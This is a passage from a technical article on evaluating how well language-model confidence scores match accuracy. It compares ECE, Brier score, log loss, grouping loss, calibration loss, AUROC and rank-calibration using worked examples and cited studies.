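The second term doesn't depend on *c*, and the first is 0 only when *c* equals *q*, so a system scores best by reporting its actual probability of being right. If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, a system that is right 70% of the time would score 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30, its best possible score, by reporting 1. ECE avoids this problem only because it averages within groups before taking the absolute value.

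Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong output at confidence 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the log-loss total. At 0.9999 it adds almost 1 to the Brier total and 9.2 to the log-loss total, and at 1 the log loss is infinite. Generated tokens often have probabilities that round to 1, so one wrong token, or one correct token mislabeled as wrong, can make the log loss of an entire test set infinite. Anyone who uses log loss on such tokens has to cap the confidences below 1 and state the cap.

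Language models are also trained to minimise log loss, but a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low log loss here, because training uses the probability of the next token in the reference text rather than the probability that an output is right.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the difference between A and B comes from. Group the outputs by confidence, and write *n<sub>k</sub>* for the size of group *k*, *c<sub>k</sub>* for its confidence, *a<sub>k</sub>* for its accuracy and *a* for the overall accuracy. Then

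$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.1725 |

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right. Miscalibration worsens B's score by 0.0025, while separating its good outputs from its doubtful ones improves it by 0.04.

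A developer can remove B's reliability term by replacing 0.95 with 0.9 and 0.45 with 0.5, but rescaling can't give A any resolution, because it would change all of A's confidences in the same way.

Real systems show the same trade-off. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They compared three confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right: confidence stated in verbal grades such as "fairly confident", the output of a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it answers), and agreement among ten sampled answers.

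| Signal | ECE, 10 bins (points) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 3.3 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 3.4 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 6.8 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution and the worst Brier score. Much like system A, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set it never rose above 0.50 after recalibration. The table pools all ten combinations, so some of the resolution may come from telling easy question sets from hard ones. That would help less in practice, where a user usually wants to tell right from wrong answers to similar questions.

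A low ECE for stated confidence may also hold for only one way of asking for that confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for it both as a verbal grade and as a number from 0 to 100, the rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.13.

### Opposite errors at the same confidence

Resolution only measures how accuracy differs between outputs with different confidences. Suppose A writes the same texts as B. A then gives every output a confidence of 0.7, although 90% are right in one half and 50% in the other. It is underconfident by 20 percentage points on the first half and overconfident by 20 on the second. Narrower bins exposed the errors of the system with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89, but neither they nor any of the bin-free estimators would reveal A's errors, because all of its outputs have the same confidence.

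Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate this error, which is called grouping loss. Write *Q* for an output's true chance of being right, given its input, and *C* for the average of *Q* over all outputs with the same confidence. For the Brier score,

$$\text{grouping loss}=\mathbb E\,(Q-C)^2,\qquad \text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}+\text{grouping loss}+\text{irreducible loss}$$

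Irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if the system reported *Q* for every output. If *Q* is the same for all outputs within each half, A's grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and its irreducible loss is 0.17. The grouping loss equals the resolution B gains by distinguishing the halves.

How much of the loss counts as irreducible depends on what one could know. The answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so with complete knowledge *Q* would always be 1 or 0, and all of A's 0.21 would be grouping loss. In practice an evaluator can only look for differences between identifiable groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and compare accuracy across these regions for outputs with the same confidence. If confidence is 0.7 but accuracy is 0.6 in one region and 0.8 in another of equal size, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. Their estimator subtracts the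 differences that arise by chance in small regions and those that arise because bins mix different confidences.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its sampled answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy over the whole set. The match was also satisfactory for American and French people, but confidence was far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and worse for obscure people than for famous ones. The overall ECE would therefore have been little help to a user judging the model's confidence in its answers about Chinese scientists.

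Chen and colleagues' estimate of the grouping loss was nevertheless tiny, equivalent to a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. The estimate is a lower bound, and like ECE it is an average, so a large error on a small group hardly changes it. Plotting the calibration of each group one by one was more informative than this single number. To correct the errors, they recalibrated each group separately, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

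### Rare tokens and costly errors

A low ECE can hide overconfidence on words that are rare but important. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a set of translated medical leaflets are dosage numbers. The system gives every token a confidence of 0.95, but only 65% of the dosage numbers are right, compared with 95.6% of the other tokens. Overall accuracy is 95%, so the ECE is 0, although the system is overconfident by 30 percentage points on the dosage numbers.

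The problem also has little effect on a proper score. Lowering the confidence of the numbers to 0.65 would improve the Brier score by only 0.002, from about 0.048 to 0.046. The earlier finding on end-of-sentence tokens is another case where the majority of tokens hide an error in a rarer one that matters.

The straightforward solution is to score important token types separately. A test set of 75,000 tokens would contain about 1,500 numbers, enough to clearly reveal a 30-point error even if tokens in the same sentence are correlated. The evaluator should choose the types beforehand, because among dozens of types a few will look badly calibrated by chance.

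Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that automated agents can take actions to which they gave a very low probability, and that standard calibration measures won't detect this. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 steps, the mistake barely changes any average over steps.

### The argument against judging by calibration

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude from the problem with systems like A that calibration metrics should play no part in judging how good a system's probabilities are. They start from the fact that people use probabilities to choose between actions, each with a loss that depends on what turns out to be true. The sensible choice is the action with the lowest expected loss according to the reported probability. Probabilities are therefore good to the extent that the decisions based on them lead to low losses.

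Suppose checking an output incurs a loss of 1 and an uncaught error incurs a loss of 4. Leaving an output with confidence *c* unchecked has an expected loss of 4(1 − *c*), so checking is better whenever *c* is below 0.75. A's user checks everything, for a loss of 1 per output. B's user checks only the half at 0.45, which adds an average of 0.5 per output, and the errors in the other half add 0.2. The average loss is therefore 0.7 for B and 1 for A, although A is the calibrated one.

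For a given set of costs, the cost of the decision that a probability leads to is a proper score. An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can average this score over many possible sets. Ferrer and Ramos show that one natural average gives log loss, and that another, with less weight on the most unequal costs, gives the Brier score. They recommend log loss as the default because severe mistakes matter most in high-stakes uses.

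If a system is calibrated, nobody can make better decisions by reinterpreting its confidence, but that confidence may contain no information. Ferrer and Ramos therefore call calibration neither necessary nor sufficient for useful probabilities. If two systems differ in a proper score, one should choose the system with the better score, whatever their calibration errors.

They give an example in which the worse of two image classifiers has the lower ECE. A recalibrated ResNet-20 had an ECE of 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 for an uncorrected RepVGG-A2. But RepVGG-A2 had the lower log loss, and its decisions incurred smaller penalties under all three sets of penalties they tried.

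A proper score's ranking holds on average over costs, though, and can fail for a particular cost. If an uncaught error costs 15 instead of 4, checking is worthwhile below a confidence of 0.933. B's user therefore accepts the outputs with a confidence of 0.95 unchecked, but only 90% of them are right, and B's average cost per output is 1.25. A's user still checks everything, at a cost of 1 per output. Here B's small calibration error gives it the higher cost. Ferrer and Ramos advise using the actual costs whenever they are known.

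A language model's decisions may also be inconsistent with its stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, so answering has a positive expected score if confidence is above two thirds. When a model had stated a confidence of 90 or higher, it still passed 27% of the time. For such a system, the loss calculated for decisions based on stated confidence doesn't predict what the system will do.

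### Calibration loss as a diagnostic

Ferrer and Ramos keep one use for calibration metrics, which is to tell a developer whether a system needs recalibrating. For this they recommend calibration loss:

$$\text{calibration loss}=\text{score before recalibration}-\text{score after recalibration}$$

Any proper score will do. The developer fits a correction on held-out data, or on parts of the test set in turn, and applies it only to outputs that were not used to fit it. For B, a perfect correction lowers the Brier score from 0.1725 to 0.17, so the calibration loss is 0.0025, or 1.4% of the score. Recalibrating B would therefore improve the score very little, and the developer's effort is better spent on something else.

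ECE has no such interpretation, because no proper score contains it as a component. One of Ferrer and Ramos's examples is a system that judges whether two recordings have the same speaker. Its ECE was 8.6 points, or 1.8 when they scored just the top choice. Yet its log loss was almost twice that of a system that always reports the base rates, and recalibration removed 99.6% of that loss. The system was good apart from its badly scaled probabilities, and neither ECE value reflected how bad the scaling was.

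The measured calibration loss depends on which correction is used. In a simulation, temperature scaling could not repair probabilities computed for the wrong class frequencies, so the measured loss was too low. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, overfitted a set of 400 examples and produced a negative loss. Because a small calibration loss can mean either a well-calibrated system or an unsuitable correction, more than one correction is worth trying.

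(Silva Filho and colleagues use "calibration loss" for what is called reliability above. The two agree if the correction is perfect.)

### The case for reporting calibration separately

A proper score depends on both the quality of the confidence estimates and the difficulty of the task. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible system on a very unpredictable task or from a poor system on an easy one.

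The problem is worse for text generators. Two classifiers tested on the same images are scored against the same labels, but two translation systems write different texts, and each text gets its own labels. A system C that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than B's 0.1725, although its confidence is as uninformative as A's. C may well be the better translator, but its Brier score isn't evidence that its confidence is better.

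Ferrer and Ramos propose dividing the score by the score of a system that always reports the base rate. This gives 1 for A and C and 0.82 for B. A value above 1 means that the confidences are worse than always reporting the base rate. Dividing removes the effect of overall accuracy, but the result still depends on how predictable the errors are, and some errors may be impossible to foresee from the input.

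Several labels per output would help separate those. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, worked on medical images that several experts had labeled. With at least two independent labels per image, they could estimate without bins how far the reported probabilities were from the experts' true rates of agreement. For a translation, several people would need to judge each output.

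Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score alongside the main score, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a gap in the method. Ferrer and Ramos see no practical use in a calibration score when nobody can change the system. But a user who knows that B is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 can adjust for this, and would have checked everything when an uncaught error carried a penalty of 15. A reliability diagram is more useful than an ECE for this purpose.

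The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Both note that a constant forecast can have perfect calibration, and by either paper's reasoning, ECE is a poor basis for choosing A over B. Reporting the Brier score together with its reliability and resolution meets most of both papers' requirements. These scores show which system's confidence is more useful overall and how much of the remaining loss a simple rescaling could fix.

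### Measures of ordering

Sometimes a user only needs to know which outputs to check first. The usual measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong output in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Random ranking gives 0.5.

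All of A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. B assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 64% of its right outputs and 17% of its wrong ones. The right output therefore has the higher confidence in 54% of right-wrong pairs and ties in 40%, which gives B an AUROC of 0.74.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B reported 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.95 and 0.45, its AUROC would still be 0.74. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. However, AUROC doesn't show where to set a threshold, and it doesn't measure calibration. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a signal can separate right from wrong output, either. In the June 2026 study of Aya23 and Llama3-70B, the signal with the lowest ECE was poor at finding wrong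 tokens.

AUROC also depends on the mix of inputs. A signal that gives 0.9 to every answer on an easy question set and 0.3 to every answer on a hard one will have an AUROC well above 0.5 on the two sets combined, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either set.

Another approach, selective prediction, is to withhold the least confident outputs and measure the accuracy of the rest. Withholding half of B's outputs raises accuracy from 70% to 90%, while withholding half of A's, which can only be done at random, leaves it at 70%. Some papers plot accuracy against the share withheld and report the area under the curve, which is 0.70 for A and 0.84 for B.

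*Uncertainty in Language Models* objects that this area mostly reflects how good the model is. System C has an area of 0.95 even though its confidence is useless, because 95% of the remaining outputs are right however many it withholds. The area is a fair measure only for comparing different confidence signals on the same outputs, or for describing a whole product, where the user cares how accurate the released outputs are, not why.

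### Rank-calibration

AUROC needs a right-or-wrong label, so graded quality scores require a cut-off. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, the choice of cut-off determined which signal scored best. On trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, the probability of the whole answer looked worse than the other signals when the cut-off was a word-overlap score of 0.2 or less, but it was the best signal when the cut-off was above 0.8.

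Rank-calibration, mentioned earlier as a way around the cut-off, checks only whether average quality rises with confidence. To measure this, write *r*(*c*) for the average quality of outputs with confidence *c*. For each output, one compares its rank by confidence with its rank by *r*. The rank-calibration error is the average difference:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\mathbb E_{C}\,\Bigl|\,P_{C'}\bigl(r(C')\ge r(C)\bigr)-P_{C'}\bigl(C'\ge C\bigr)\Bigr|$$

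where *C* and *C′* are the confidences of two outputs drawn independently.

To estimate it, the evaluator sorts the outputs by confidence into equal-count bins, then compares the bins' order by confidence with their order by average quality. Suppose four bins, from lowest to highest confidence, have average quality 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80. The middle two are in the wrong order. For each bin, the evaluator finds the share of other bins that rank at least as high, once by confidence and once by quality. The two shares are equal for the outer bins. For each middle bin, one share is one third and the other is two thirds, a difference of about 33 percentile points. The error is the average difference, (0 + 33 + 33 + 0) / 4, or about 17 percentile points.

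For right-or-wrong labels, the paper proves that a rescaling that keeps the order can turn any signal with no rank-calibration error into a calibrated confidence. B, for example, becomes calibrated when 0.95 is changed to 0.9 and 0.45 to 0.5. The paper also proves that the size of one error doesn't determine the other, because ECE and rank-calibration error can each take any value above 0 and up to 50 points, in any combination.

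Rank-calibration error, however, is 0 for both system A and system B, so it doesn't distinguish them either. B's higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, and A never ranks one output above another, so it never ranks any wrongly. Like ECE, rank-calibration error has to be paired with a measure that rewards useful distinctions between outputs.

It also ignores the size of differences in quality. Two bins with average quality 0.601 and 0.600 in the wrong order count as much as two with 0.80 and 0.40. Chance can easily swap bins of nearly equal quality, so the estimate is noisy when quality hardly changes with confidence. For a signal that varies continuously but has no relation to quality, the definition gives an error of 50 points, but the estimate with 20 bins averages only 35 because noise in a finite sample puts the bins in random order. According to the paper, nobody has yet analysed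 the estimate's statistical behaviour thoroughly.

### Training likelihood to follow quality

Some work on translation uses the word "calibration" for yet another property. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, trained models to give better translations a higher likelihood. For each of about 2,000 English sentences per target language, they sampled 16 translations from GPT-4o mini and had an automatic quality estimator score them. They then trained the translation model to minimise

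$$\mathcal L=-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{z_i-\mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

where *k* is the number of translations of the sentence, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the model's log-probability for the *i*-th translation and *q<sub>i</sub>* is its quality score. The *μ* and *σ* are the means and standard deviations of each. This is the negative of the Pearson correlation, so the loss is lowest when likelihood and quality rise and fall together in a straight line.

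Bilingual judges compared 200 of the method's English–Chinese translations with those of a strong model of the same size, and rated 106 better and 32 worse. A beam search with five candidates did about as well as drawing 100 samples and picking the best with a quality estimator. The larger trained model's likelihood also agreed better with expert ratings of English–German translations than CometKiwi, an estimator trained on human judgements, did.

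None of this makes the likelihoods calibrated in the sense of ECE. Suppose three translations have quality 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and log-probabilities of −10, −12 and −14. The correlation is perfect. Subtracting 90 from all three log-probabilities divides each probability by about 10<sup>39</sup> but leaves the correlation unchanged. Even before the subtraction, the best translation has a probability of about 0.00005, far below a 90% chance of being right. Wu and colleagues present this insensitivity to scale as an advantage for training, and they add ordinary training on the best-scoring translation to keep the probabilities within a sensible range.

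The training also compares only translations of the same sentence. A model could rank each sentence's translations perfectly and still give all translations of a hard sentence a higher likelihood than those of an easy one, which would mislead a user deciding which sentences to check. The test against expert ratings compared different sentences and suggests that this wasn't a serious problem, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

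For decoding, correlation is arguably a better target than calibration. Beam search returned "It's ok" instead of "That's awesome" because it ranked two candidates for the same sentence in the wrong order, and correcting that order is enough to fix the output. Confidence needs to be calibrated when someone reads it as a probability.

### What each score needs

| Score | Question it answers | Inputs |
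|---|---|---|
| ECE | How far is confidence from accuracy, on average? | Confidence from 0 to 1, correctness labels, bins |
| Brier score or log loss | How good are the confidences overall for these outputs? | Confidence from 0 to 1, correctness labels |
| Resolution | How much does accuracy differ between confidence levels? | Confidence levels or bins, correctness labels |
| Calibration loss | How much would recalibration improve a proper score? | As for the Brier score, plus separate data to fit a correction |
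| Grouping loss | How much does accuracy vary among outputs with the same confidence? | As for ECE, plus features of the inputs (gives a lower bound) |
| AUROC | How often does a right output have higher confidence than a wrong one? | Any score that orders the outputs, right-or-wrong labels |
| Accuracy after withholding | How good are the outputs that remain? | Any score that orders the outputs, labels or quality scores |
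| Rank-calibration error | Does average quality rise with confidence? | Any score that orders the outputs, labels or quality scores, bins |
| Correlation with quality | Do likelihood and quality rise and fall together? | Log-probabilities, quality scores, and several outputs per input if used for training |
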